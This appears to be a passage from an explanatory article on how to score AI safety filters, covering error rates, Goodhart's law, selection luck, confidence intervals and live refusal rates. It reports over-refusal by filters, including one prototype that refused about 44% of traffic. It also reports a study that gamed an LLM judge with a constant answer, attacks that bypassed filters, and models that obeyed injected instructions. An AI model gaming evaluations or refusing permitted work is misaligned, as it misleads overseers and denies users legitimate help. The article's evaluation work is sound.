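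The name "macro F1" can also refer to two different calculations. Both treat harmful and harmless items as separate classes, each with its own precision and recall. The first calculates an F1 for each class and averages them. The second averages precision and recall over the classes, then calculates F1 from those averages. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, prove that the two scores can differ by almost 0.5 and show that the two calculations can rank classifiers differently. One of their examples is equivalent to a filter that catches all 100 harmful items but also blocks 10,000 of 10,100 harmless ones. It scores 0.02 on the first calculation and 0.50 on the second. Opitz and Burst recommend the first.

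### Unusable verdicts

A language model used as a filter sometimes returns an answer that no program can read as "safe" or "unsafe". Oblakov and colleagues leave such items out when calculating scores. In the worst case, a filter gave no usable verdict on 421 of the 1,709 items in a dataset. If it was right on 90% of the others, counting every unusable verdict as an error would cut its accuracy to 68%. As they point out, leaving these items out never gives a lower score than counting them as errors. Their own filter gains almost nothing from this, since it gave no usable verdict on only 3 of 77,643 items.

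A missing result can matter even more. The filter WildGuard has no score on one of the four datasets in the PolyGuard group, so its group score of 0.834 comes from the other three. Entering zero for the missing dataset would reduce both the group score and the overall score to zero.

*SafePyramid* (2026), which tests whether models can apply a written policy, also excludes refused cases but reports the refusal rate separately. Litvak uses other models to settle unclear replies, so every email is counted, but a company that installs only the original model won't have the others.

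What matters in use is what the surrounding software does when it can't read a verdict. It may let the item through (failing open) or block it (failing closed). Take an invented filter tested on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items. It gives usable verdicts on 800 harmful items, of which it blocks 720, and on 950 harmless ones, of which it blocks 19:

| Treatment of unusable verdicts | Recall | FPR | Safetility |
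|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 90% | 2.0% | 81% |
| Let the items through | 72% | 1.9% | 52% |
| Block the items | 92% | 6.9% | 73% |
| Count them all as errors | 72% | 6.9% | 45% |

The second and third rows describe systems that someone could run. An evaluator who doesn't know which one applies should publish both.

### Kinds of harm

An average over kinds of harm can hide a topic on which the filter performs poorly. On Russian chatbot replies about cybercrime, HiveTraceGuard-Pro has an F1 of 84.3% and an FPR of 37.3%, and its scores on non-violent crime are the same. Over all 17 topics in this test, with requests and replies together, its FPR is 8.2%, and in five topics it blocks no harmless replies.

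The paper reports separate results for 16 of the 17 topics. It doesn't name the last topic but includes it in the totals. Subtracting the 16 from the totals shows that the filter misses about 24% of the harmful items in the unnamed topic, compared with at most 5.5% in any other. Readers can't see this difference from the overall miss rate of 4.4%.

Weighting every category equally helps only a little. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) works through an example with classes of 50, 30 and 20 items, in which recall on the smallest class is 50%. Pooled recall is 80.0% and the average over classes is 74.4%, and a reader cannot tell from either figure which class is weakest. An attacker who can choose among several kinds of harm will look for the one the filter misses most often.

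Misses in different categories also do different amounts of harm. Suppose two filters each miss 10 of 100 harmful requests, so they have the same recall, but one misses insults and the other misses requests for help with weapons. If a missed insult is as bad as 2 wrong blocks and a missed weapons request is as bad as 500, the first filter's misses are as bad as 20 wrong blocks and the second's are as bad as 5,000. Expected cost can easily account for this, because a team can give each category its own weight and add up the results.

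### What to publish beside an average

The most useful thing to publish is a file with the four counts for every dataset and category, plus the number of unusable verdicts of each kind. With it, readers can apply their own weights and calculate any of the averages above. The report should state which mean was used, the order of the steps and how unusable verdicts were treated. It should also give the lowest recall and the highest FPR in any category next to the headline figure, with the number of items used to calculate each.

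Evaluators also need to check how much a ranking depends on any single group. They can recompute it without each group in turn, then without all the groups that a ranked filter's developer built, and publish the range of places each filter takes. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's range would include third place with all groups, fifth without its developer's own, and sixth or lower without RTP-LX.

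## What happens when filters are tuned to the score

A ranking can also become misleading when developers use it to choose between versions of a filter. A team tries several prompts, thresholds or training sets, keeps the version with the best score and reports that score. Even without cheating, the reported score can be too high, and the chosen filter can perform worse in use than one the team rejected.

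### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure stops it from tracking the goal behind it.

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest measured value also selects for noise that happened to raise it. A team that tests 110 filter configurations and keeps the best will probably keep one that scored well partly because its test was easy.

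In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, optimisation leads outside the range in which anyone checked the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Among ordinary filters, a higher F1 usually means a better filter. But if a team keeps lowering a weak filter's threshold to raise F1, the filter ends up blocking nearly everything, and a higher F1 no longer means a better filter.

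The causal variant occurs when someone changes something that accompanies the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, but a chatbot doesn't become more informative by learning to write longer answers. A filter team makes the same mistake if it fills its training data with harmless prompts phrased like those in the test. The FPR on the test falls, but the filter still blocks other harmless prompts as before.

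In the adversarial variant, people with their own goals respond to the measure or to the system it shaped. Attackers work out what a filter looks for and write messages that get past it.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional variant of Goodhart's law unavoidable, since every inexact measure has some noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest variant to address, because ordinary statistics can correct for it. It treats the extremal variant as harder to anticipate, because the change in behaviour is sharp. Both views of the regressional variant hold for filters, since a team can't prevent luck from inflating the top-scoring filter's score but can estimate by how much.

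El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that further optimisation of a measure is either useless or actively harmful, depending on how often the measure is wildly wrong (the tail of its errors). An error of a point or two from a small test sample is mild. A benchmark score is wildly wrong when a prompt does well on the benchmark and then blocks 72% of legitimate emails with mismatched domains, and a long search for high scores is likely to find such prompts.

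### The luckiest of 110 configurations

Suppose that a benchmark compares 110 equally good configurations, each with a true recall of 90% and a true FPR of 5%. Each then has a true net effectiveness of +85. On 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, chance gives the measured score a standard deviation of:

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) = 0.0117, or 1.17 points

On average, the highest of 110 independent draws from a normal distribution is 2.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is 85 + 2.54 × 1.17, or about +88. On new items, the winner would average +85, like all the others.

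The table gives the winner's expected advantage from luck alone, in points of net effectiveness:

| Equally good configurations | 100 items per class | 1,000 items per class | 10,000 items per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 110 | 9.4 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 |

Using a larger test set reduces the advantage much more than comparing fewer candidates does. The advantage also shrinks if the configurations tend to make the same mistakes, which may happen when they are all tested on the same emails. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the advantage falls from 3.0 points to 2.1.

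Litvak's 110 configurations differed widely in quality, so luck doesn't explain why the best ones beat the baseline prompt. But the four with the highest Safetility have net effectiveness scores between +89.1 and +91.7, and chance could easily produce a spread that small.

When the configurations' true scores differ, a team can shrink the winner's score towards the average. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points around a mean of +85, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 1.17 points. On average, 3² / (3² + 1.17²), or 87%, of an observed lead over the mean is real. A winner at +90 therefore has an expected true score of about +89.3.

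### Three rounds of prompt tuning

Litvak developed the tuned prompts on Google's Gemini models. In the first round, a security-minded system prompt replaced the neutral one, while the wording that accompanied each email stayed balanced. The second round separated signs of phishing that are hard to fake from signs that are easy to fake, such as tone, and told the model to rely on whether the sender's domain matched the link's. The third added a warning that the content of an email can mislead. The last two rows below are for Gemini 3 Flash, and the Safetility figures follow from the published rates:

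| Stage | Recall | FPR | Net effectiveness | Safetility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | about 60% | about 10% | +50 | 18% |
| Round 1 | about 80% | about 9% | +71 | 40% |
| Round 2 | 81.8% | 1.0% | +80.8 | 67% |
| Round 3 | 88.0% | 0.7% | +87.3 | 77% |

Some attempts failed. Showing the model only the link, without the surrounding email, gave a false-positive rate of 33%. Requiring high-confidence evidence before blocking cut recall to about 50%.

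A gain of 37 points is far too large to be luck. The prompts also worked on models that Litvak had not used for tuning. GPT-4o-mini's recall rose from an average of 33% under the core prompts to 94%. The published figures imply that Claude Haiku 4.5's net effectiveness rose from +13 to +73, because its FPR fell from 81% to about 3% while its recall fell from 94.6% to 75.4%. Even so, Litvak counts the fall in recall as damage done by narrow instructions.

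Litvak used different models for tuning and final testing, but apparently the same 2,000 emails. Tuning could therefore have fitted the prompts to any regularity in those emails, including the matching domains in nearly all the legitimate ones.

Attackers can also exploit this tuning. Litvak's four top-scoring configurations lost 32 to 69 points of recall on phishing that satisfies the favoured signal. With the untuned baseline prompt, the models caught a larger share of these emails than of other phishing, so the weakness came from the tuning.

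Only 73 emails in the benchmark are of this kind, so each model's result is uncertain by 10 to 12 points either way. Even the smallest of the four losses is well outside that range, but the sample is too small to show which of two models with similar losses is more robust. Litvak built these emails for the test, so the results don't show how quickly real attackers would adapt.

The problem barely affects the scores because the 73 emails are only 7.3% of the phishing emails. GPT-4o-mini catches 30.1% of them and 98.7% of the rest, so its overall recall is 93.7%. If attackers made half of all phishing emails this kind, the unchanged filter's recall would fall from 93.7% to 64%, its net effectiveness from +90 to +61, and its Safetility from 87% to 41%.

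### Letting a program do the tuning

Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, handed the search to software. The system combined Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open chatbot, with four optional safety instructions and a filter that had three settings, for 48 possible configurations. Abdulkadir first tested all 48 on 50 requests for malware, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless prompts. Optuna, a standard program for finding good settings, then searched the same 48 in 24 trials, using only ten prompts of each kind. It minimised this sum, with each term put on a common scale:

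0.4 × malware success + 0.4 × jailbreak success + 0.1 × harmful replies to harmless prompts + 0.1 × delay

Optuna found configurations about as good as the best from the full search in about an eighth of the time. Its trials used 720 prompts instead of 7,200, though retesting the best five on the full sets added another 750. Safety gains were modest. Jailbreaks succeeded 98% of the time with no safeguards and still about 90% of the time in many protected configurations.

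A configuration tested on only ten prompts can score well by luck. If 24 configurations each had a true failure rate of 45% on malware requests and their errors were independent, the best of them would appear to fail on only about 16%. Retesting the finalists on 50 prompts reduces this problem, but the full search had already used those prompts, so no final test used fresh data.

A worse fault is that no term in the sum increases when the system refuses a harmless request. Abdulkadir describes the third term as a stand-in for over-refusal, but it counts replies that a classifier judges harmful, which seldom include polite refusals. Refusals are also short, so they can reduce the delay.

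The published results suggest that this mattered. With no filter, the classifier flagged 42% of the exchanges that began with a harmless prompt. The "mild" setting replaces a reply with a stock refusal when the classifier puts the chance of harm at 50% or more. The "strict" setting does so only at 80% or more, so "mild" blocks more. If the evaluation also used a 50% cutoff, the mild filter refused roughly 42% of the harmless prompts, while the third term improved from 0.42 to 0.22. The best trial in the search used the mild filter.

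Abdulkadir acknowledges that using one classifier as both filter and judge hides the mistakes it makes in both roles, and recommends that a real product treat safety and helpfulness as separate objectives or use constraints.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, tuned their filter to reduce over-blocking. The filter checks an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out, and after its first stage of training it blocked too many safe ones. In the second stage, they gave more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the filter was judging less accurately. The gap between the two accuracies was 8.0 points, compared with 13.0 points after the same training without this weighting. Agents using the filter completed up to 6.7 percentage points more of their tasks, and attacks succeeded only 0.3 points more often.

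Equal accuracy is still a choice about the price of errors, because wrong blocks will far outnumber misses when harmful actions are rare.

### Trading one error for the other

Oblakov and colleagues recorded in unusual detail how tuning changed both kinds of error in HiveTraceGuard-Pro. One test uses Russian requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout, which makes the text look like nonsense. After they rebalanced the disguised examples in the training data just before the release, the miss rate on this test rose from 6.1% to 12.5% and the false-positive rate fell from 35.8% to 26.2%. Their main score, the F1 over all disguised requests, only went from 0.849 to 0.852, so a reader who followed it alone would have missed both changes.

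An earlier repair shows how a team can end up training a filter for its test. The program that scrambled the test requests left five Russian letters unchanged, but the program that scrambled the training data turned them into punctuation marks. An early version of the filter missed 67.5% of harmful requests in this test. Oblakov and colleagues changed the training data's scrambling program to match the test's, and after the later rebalancing the filter missed 12.5%. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the improvement may not be due only to this change. On a standard Russian keyboard, those five letters share keys with punctuation marks, so the old training data were probably closer to real typing mistakes. The paper has no separate result for text that people actually mistyped.

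After the release version, the team tried six more rounds of added data. Each new version had to pass a test that no results had become significantly worse. No round improved both error rates on disguised text. One round, aimed at reducing over-blocking, cut the FPR on the borderline prompts of OR-Bench-hard from 61% to 20%, but the team rejected it because it raised the miss rate on disguised harmful requests from 9.7% to 11.6%.

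Whether it was right to reject that version depends on the mix of traffic and on how bad a miss is compared with a wrong block. A rule against any significant regression doesn't take these into account. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, all the harmful ones are disguised, and 1% of the harmless ones are as hard as those in OR-Bench-hard. The rejected version would miss about two more harmful requests and wrongly block about 40 fewer harmless ones. If nothing else changed, it would be the better filter unless a miss was more than about 21 times as bad as a wrong block.

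### Random detectors and constant answers

Other fields have longer experience with people tuning systems to a score. Engineers use anomaly detectors to find faults in streams of measurements, such as readings from a spacecraft, and for years they scored these detectors by point-adjusted F1. This method counts a whole fault as detected if the detector flags any moment within it, on the grounds that one timely alarm is enough. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which the adjustment raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

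The adjustment can also give random guessing a high score. Suppose that faults last 100 moments and make up 10% of the data, and that a detector flags 2% of moments at random. It has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of flagging a given fault at least once. The adjustment raises its F1 from 3% to about 85%. In 2022 Kim and colleagues showed that random scores could match or beat published detectors on this measure, so some of the reported progress may not have been real.

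Researchers have since moved to other scores, and Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether random guessing can still do well on them. On 250 data series, a single random detector reached 90% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of the series, whichever new score Lyu used. Keeping the best of several random attempts made that share much higher for some scores. With affiliation-F1, the best of three attempts reached that level on a quarter of the series, and the best of 41 on 98%. With AUROC, the best of 41 did so on 60%. For most scores based on precision, the share stayed at 14% or below, because a random detector's precision can't rise far above the base rate when faults are rare. NAB, another group of data, was an exception when the number of attempts was large.

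The results for AUROC are so poor partly because each series contains only one fault. Luck matters less in a safety test with more harmful items. On a set with 61 harmful and 884 harmless replies, the best of 41 random filters would have an expected AUROC of only about 0.58. Lyu recommends that researchers report a single run or state how many they tried. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) recommends rerunning random baselines from time to time as detectors and data change.

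Several popular chatbot benchmarks use a language model to judge which of two answers is better. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted a program that gives the same answer to every question. On AlpacaEval 2.0 it won 86.5% of comparisons after a correction for length, against 57.5% for the best verified chatbot. It also matched or beat the best chatbots on two other benchmarks. The researchers found the winning answer by searching for text that confused the judge. Constant answers that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of the time, so a quick check with a few trivial answers would have missed the problem. The judge was a GPT-4 model from 2023, and current judges may not have the same weakness. Over-refusal tests can fail in the same way when a language model decides which replies count as refusals.

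Unlike the filter developers, Zheng and colleagues cheated on purpose, to show that it was possible. Litvak and Oblakov and colleagues published the weaknesses of their own systems, and Abdulkadir listed many of the limits of a small experiment. None of these studies found a vendor gaming a safety score, so they are evidence about ordinary tuning by people who wanted a better filter. Attackers do act deliberately, but they target the filter and don't need to know or care how anyone scores it.

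### When is a score safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied this question for systems that learn by maximising a reward. They call a stand-in for the real goal hackable if it ranks two possible behaviours in the opposite order from the goal. In one example, a robot should clean three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for two of the rooms is safe, but rewarding it for only one is not, because the robot would then prefer cleaning that room to cleaning the other two.

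The example also applies to filters. Suppose that three kinds of harm matter equally and a test covers two of them. If every available filter catches either all or none of each kind, the test may give a better and a worse filter the same score, or rank one of two equally good filters higher, but it never ranks a worse filter above a better one. If filters can catch any share of each kind, it can. For example, a change that raises recall on one tested kind from 90% to 95% and lowers it on the untested kind from 90% to 50% improves the score but makes the filter much worse.

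Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. When behaviour can vary continuously, a stand-in is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the goal does, or if either the stand-in or the goal treats them all as equal. This holds even when only behaviours that come close to the best score are considered. With a finite list of options, a useful unhackable stand-in always exists provided that the options don't all lie along one line, a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds as a correction. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the score a team uses is such a stand-in.

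Net effectiveness and expected cost are both weighted sums of the two error rates. If a team can adjust recall and false-positive rate freely, the two measures will rank some pair of filters differently unless they use the same relative weights.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. One badly ordered pair makes a score hackable, even if no developer would ever come across it, and they stress that a hackable score may never lead to hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical standard, under which hacking occurs when optimising the stand-in serves the real goal worse than some baseline behaviour did. For a filter, the natural baseline is the previous version or no filter at all. A detector whose threshold maximises net effectiveness can fail even this easier standard by doing more harm through wrong blocks than it prevents.

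### Defences and what each one misses

A reserved test set that the team uses only once removes selection luck. In the example with 110 equal configurations, the winner's score would return to about +85, give or take 2.3 points, on 1,000 fresh items of each class. If the team runs five finalists on the reserved set and reports the best, luck again adds about 1.4 points. A random split of the original data also doesn't remove any shortcuts. If Litvak had set aside half of the emails, nearly all the legitimate ones in that half would still have had matching domains. To expose a shortcut, the reserved items must come from a different source, as with Oblakov and colleagues' items, which differed in style.

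A team that only wants to avoid fooling itself can hold its own reserved set. For a public leaderboard, where vendors may have a reason to cheat, someone else should hold the set and limit the number of submissions.

Adding more scores helps less than people might expect. Manheim and Garrabrant note that using several measures leads to dynamics similar to those of using one, and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) treats some distortion as unavoidable. Recall, FPR, F1 and Safetility all come from the same four counts, so a shortcut that improves one of them on a flawed test set can improve them all. Adding a second test set from another source gives more protection than adding another score.

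Replacing the summed score with a constraint, such as the highest recall with an FPR of at most 1%, stops a team from raising recall through unlimited over-blocking. But a filter that exceeds the limit can still pass by chance. On 1,000 harmless items, a filter with a true FPR of 1.5% has about a 12% chance of blocking ten or fewer and passing. If a team tries 20 such filters and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 92%. Allowing at most four wrong blocks, which keeps the upper 95% confidence limit below 1%, cuts that chance to about 2%. But a filter with a true FPR of 0.5% would also fail this stricter test more than half the time, so a team that uses it needs a larger harmless set.

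Changing the test regularly makes it harder to tune filters to particular items, and it brings in new kinds of attack. Virus Bulletin gets this benefit by testing spam filters on live mail. But scores from different editions are no longer comparable, because one test may be harder than another. Evaluators can account for the difference by running an unchanged old filter on every edition. If the old filter scores +88 on last year's test and +80 on this year's, a new filter that scores +83 this year is probably an improvement, even though the old filter scored higher last year.

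## Reporting the result and checking it in use

A score measured on fresh items can still mislead readers whose traffic differs from the evaluator's, or who weigh the two errors differently. Those readers need the figures behind the score so that they can recalculate it. For the invented filter with 90% recall and a 5% FPR, they fit in a small table:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Recall | 900 of 1,000 harmful items: 90.0% (95% interval 88.0% to 91.7%) |
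| FPR | 50 of 1,000 harmless items: 5.0% (3.8% to 6.5%) |
| Decision threshold | 0.5, fixed before the test |
| Another point on the curve | Threshold 0.3: 95% recall, 12% FPR |
| Precision at a 1% base rate | 15% |
| Net effectiveness | +85 (blocking everything: 0) |
| F1 on this test set | 92% (blocking everything: 67%) |

Readers can use the counts to work out expected cost at their own prices.

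If a report leaves out the FPR, a reader can often recover it. With b as the share of harmful items in the test set:

FPR = b/(1 − b) × (2 × recall/F1 − recall − 1)

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 filters on pairs of harmful and harmless texts. Their main table gives F1 and recall, with the FPR reported separately. These are four of the results for online communities, with the FPR that the formula gives if the two classes are equal in size:

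| Filter | F1 | Recall | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 75.7% | 83.4% | 37% |
| Aegis Defensive | 75.5% | 77.9% | 28% |
| MD-Judge 2 | 75.3% | 81.0% | 34% |
| WildGuard | 74.3% | 88.3% | 49% |

The F1 scores lie within 1.4 points of each other, while the FPRs run from 28% to 49%.

Readers can calculate both the class balance and the FPR from accuracy, recall and precision. In *WebAgentGuard* (2026), the detector Prompt-Guard-1 has 50.8% accuracy, 33.1% recall and 48.1% precision on a test with pop-up attacks. Those figures imply that 48% of the items are attacks and that the FPR is 33%, the same as the recall. The detector therefore did no better than random blocking on this test, which is hard to see from its F1 of 39%.

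### Intervals for small counts

Most error bars come from the normal approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the estimate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that with 100 items, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every item right or every item wrong, the interval shrinks to a single point, as if there were no uncertainty.

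They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also picks Wilson for yes/no results. If a filter blocks a share p of n items, and z is 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 50 wrong blocks among 1,000 harmless items, the centre is 5.17% and the half-width 1.36 points, so the interval runs from 3.8% to 6.5%. For no wrong blocks among 100, the lower end is zero and the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²), or 3.84/103.84, which is 3.7%. (The common "rule of three" gives 3% for the same result because it sets only an upper limit and puts the whole 5% risk of error there.)

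Any score calculated from these rates also has a range. With 90% recall and τ set to 10%, Safetility is 80% if the FPR is 3.8% and 72% if it is 6.5%. Precision at a 1% base rate could be anywhere from 12% to 19%.

For a combined score, simulation is easier than a formula. If a filter blocks k of n items, a standard Bayesian calculation gives a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution for the plausible values of the true rate. A short program can draw 10,000 pairs of recall and FPR from these distributions, compute the score for each pair, and discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of scores. For the invented filter, the remaining net effectiveness scores range from about +82.5 to +87.

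All these intervals assume independent items. If an evaluator makes 1,000 harmless prompts by rewording 50 originals, the 1,000 may provide little more information than the 50. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for such clusters also fails on small test sets. No interval corrects for harmless items that look nothing like real traffic, which often cause a larger error.

### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

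Some evaluators avoid combined scores by choosing the false-positive rate first. They set each filter's threshold so that the filter blocks, say, 1% of harmless items, and then rank the filters by recall.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued for this method in privacy research. A membership inference attack guesses whether a record was in a model's training data. One simple attack, which guesses from how well the model fits each record, was right 60% of the time on a set in which half the records were members. But among the 1% of records that the model fitted best, where the attack's guesses should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. At an FPR of 0.1%, its recall was zero. Another published attack was right only 53.5% of the time but had a higher recall at low FPRs.

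Carlini and colleagues point out that many areas of computer security normally require low FPRs. Their argument applies only partly to safety filters, because an attacker who steals private data loses little by missing most records, whereas every miss by a filter may do harm. The better reason to set a low limit on a filter's FPR is that harmless items usually far outnumber harmful ones.

The method can reveal differences that don't appear at the default threshold. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested detectors on 150 prompt injections and 150 harmless queries. At the default threshold, Gemma4-8B caught 83% of the attacks, about as many as Clef-Flash-9B. At a 1% FPR, Gemma caught 87% and Clef-Flash at least 96%.

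With 150 harmless queries, however, a 1% limit allows only one wrong block, and the paper acknowledges that one or two borderline queries decide the threshold. The next table gives the Wilson interval for the true FPR of a filter that exactly meets its limit in the test:

| Harmless items | Meets a 1% limit | Meets a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.54% to 1.8% | 0.02% to 0.56% |
| 10,000 | 0.82% to 1.2% | 0.05% to 0.18% |
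| 100,000 | 0.94% to 1.06% | 0.08% to 0.12% |

An evaluator needs roughly 100 wrong blocks to estimate the FPR to within about a fifth of its true value. That means testing 10,000 harmless items for a 1% limit and 100,000 for a 0.1% limit. Carlini and colleagues also mention a limit of 0.001%, which would take ten million. Few safety benchmarks have nearly that many harmless items, but a company can collect them from its own traffic.

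The main weakness is that someone still has to choose the rate, and the choice can decide the ranking, as it did for the models Ovalle and colleagues compared at 5% and 10%. Choosing a limit also implies how much wrong blocks matter, without stating it. Carlini and colleagues treat recall at one FPR as an optional summary and ask for the full curve, drawn on logarithmic scales so that the low rates are visible. *LeakBoost* (2026) adds the area under the low-FPR part of the curve, on the grounds that it is more stable than a single point. Neither the curve nor the area can be calculated for a filter that returns only a verdict. Kang and colleagues left out threshold-free measures partly because commercial services such as Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock don't reveal their scores.

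Another option is to print the weights, so that readers can see them and change any they disagree with. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) sets thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates. The weight is 50 for the FPR on ordinary traffic, 5 for the miss rate and 2 for the FPR on harmless items that resemble attacks. Because these weights apply to rates, the relative weight of a single miss and a single wrong block still depends on the base rate. With one dataset of each kind and the third term ignored, a miss counts as much as 9.9 wrong blocks at a 1% base rate and 99.9 at 0.1%.

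### How filter reports present their results

Twelve reports and benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of current practice, though they are not a random sample. Five report the two error rates separately, four lead with F1 but also give an FPR for at least some tests, and three lead with F1 or recall alone.

Reporting the two rates separately makes useless filters easy to spot. *CAPTURE* (2025) lists miss rates and FPRs for prompt-injection detectors in several kinds of assistant. In a Python programming assistant, a detector from the company Deepset missed no attacks but also blocked 100% of harmless requests, just as a trivial filter that blocks everything would. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) found that Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M caught 90% of attacks hidden in retrieved documents but also flagged 69% of harmless documents.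 Detectors like this one don't receive the user's question, and without it an ordinary how-to guide looks much like an injected instruction.

Wang and colleagues report the miss rate, the FPR and the added delay side by side in their 2025 survey of jailbreak filters. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, also measure what happens after the filter's decision. They attacked simulated household robots, which carried out the harmful action 48% of the time with no filter. RoboGuard failed to intervene in 82% of attacks, compared with 66% for one version of Llama Guard. Yet the robots carried out the harmful action in 24% of attacks with RoboGuard, compared with 34% with Llama Guard. Ranking the two filters by recall would therefore have favoured Llama Guard, even though harm was less frequent with RoboGuard.

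*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test of injection detectors for web browsing, reports both F1 and FPR, and its results show why the FPR is needed. Among general-purpose models prompted to act as detectors, a higher F1 usually came with a higher FPR. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest FPR of the frontier models, between 3.8% and 4.8%, but an F1 of only 84% to 87%. Models that could detect an attack also didn't always resist it. In 74% of the cases where a model obeyed an injected instruction, it had flagged that instruction as an attack in a separate test.

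Oblakov and colleagues report F1 first, with both error rates below it for some test sets, and use recall alone for sets that contain only attacks. They also mark the scores of filters whose training data overlap with the test data, which more reports should do. In one case the overlap is at least 27%.

Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which blocks controversial texts, and a loose mode, which doesn't. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) leads with F1, and its published average uses whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark. A customer has to pick one mode before seeing the traffic, so no customer can run the filter that the average describes. The difference matters because strict mode had about three times the FPR of loose mode in *TWGuard*.

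### Refusals on live traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports how Anthropic's own filters performed on real conversations as well as attacks. Anthropic trained the filters on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is harmful and what is allowed. One filter reads the user's prompt and another reads the model's reply as it appears. Paid testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and none got it to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, a flaw that a test made only of attacks would have missed.

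An improved version for the same subject area refused about 1.74% of traffic. Fewer of the testers' attacks succeeded against it than against the prototype, although no one had yet designed attacks specifically against the new version. The developers mainly widened the list of explicitly permitted topics, reset the thresholds and trained on more varied examples. Much of the prototype's over-blocking therefore gave no extra protection against those attacks.

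For a third version, limited to chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the highest recall within three FPR limits. The filters could raise the FPR by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and by at most 5 points on the borderline prompts of OR-Bench. The FPR on single WildChat requests could not exceed 5%. On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, the filters then raised the refusal rate by 0.38 points, or 19 conversations. Assuming the filters never remove a refusal, the Wilson interval for this increase is 0.24 to 0.59 points.

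The added refusal rate is a better measure here than the total refusal rate, because the total includes requests the model refuses on its own, which shouldn't count against the filter.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four later systems. The exchange classifier judges each reply together with its prompt. The cascade sends everything through a cheap filter and only suspicious exchanges to a better one. In the production version, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. A serious bypass is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

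| System | Serious bypasses found | Attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper compares the production version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. That comparison overstates the new design's improvement, since the last-generation system in the same table refused only 0.073%. Cunningham and colleagues had set that system's thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, so stricter calibration or different traffic probably explains most of the drop. The production version refuses slightly more than the two systems before it. Its clearest advantage is that it needs about an eighth of the cascade's computing power.

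The differences in robustness are also less certain than they appear in the table. With one bypass in 198,000 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.028 per thousand, which is above the 0.019 measured for the last generation.

The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the filter ran on real traffic and recorded its decisions. It is a flag rate, the share of all queries flagged, so it includes correct decisions:

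flag rate = b × recall + (1 − b) × FPR

Neither term can be negative, so the FPR can't be higher than 0.05%/(1 − b), which is practically 0.05% when attacks are rare. A team can calculate this upper limit without labelling any items. It can't calculate precision the same way, because the flagged 0.05% could be almost all attacks or almost all mistakes.

The mistakes were also more common on some topics than others. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the larger classifiers did.

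### A telecoms company and three cloud platforms

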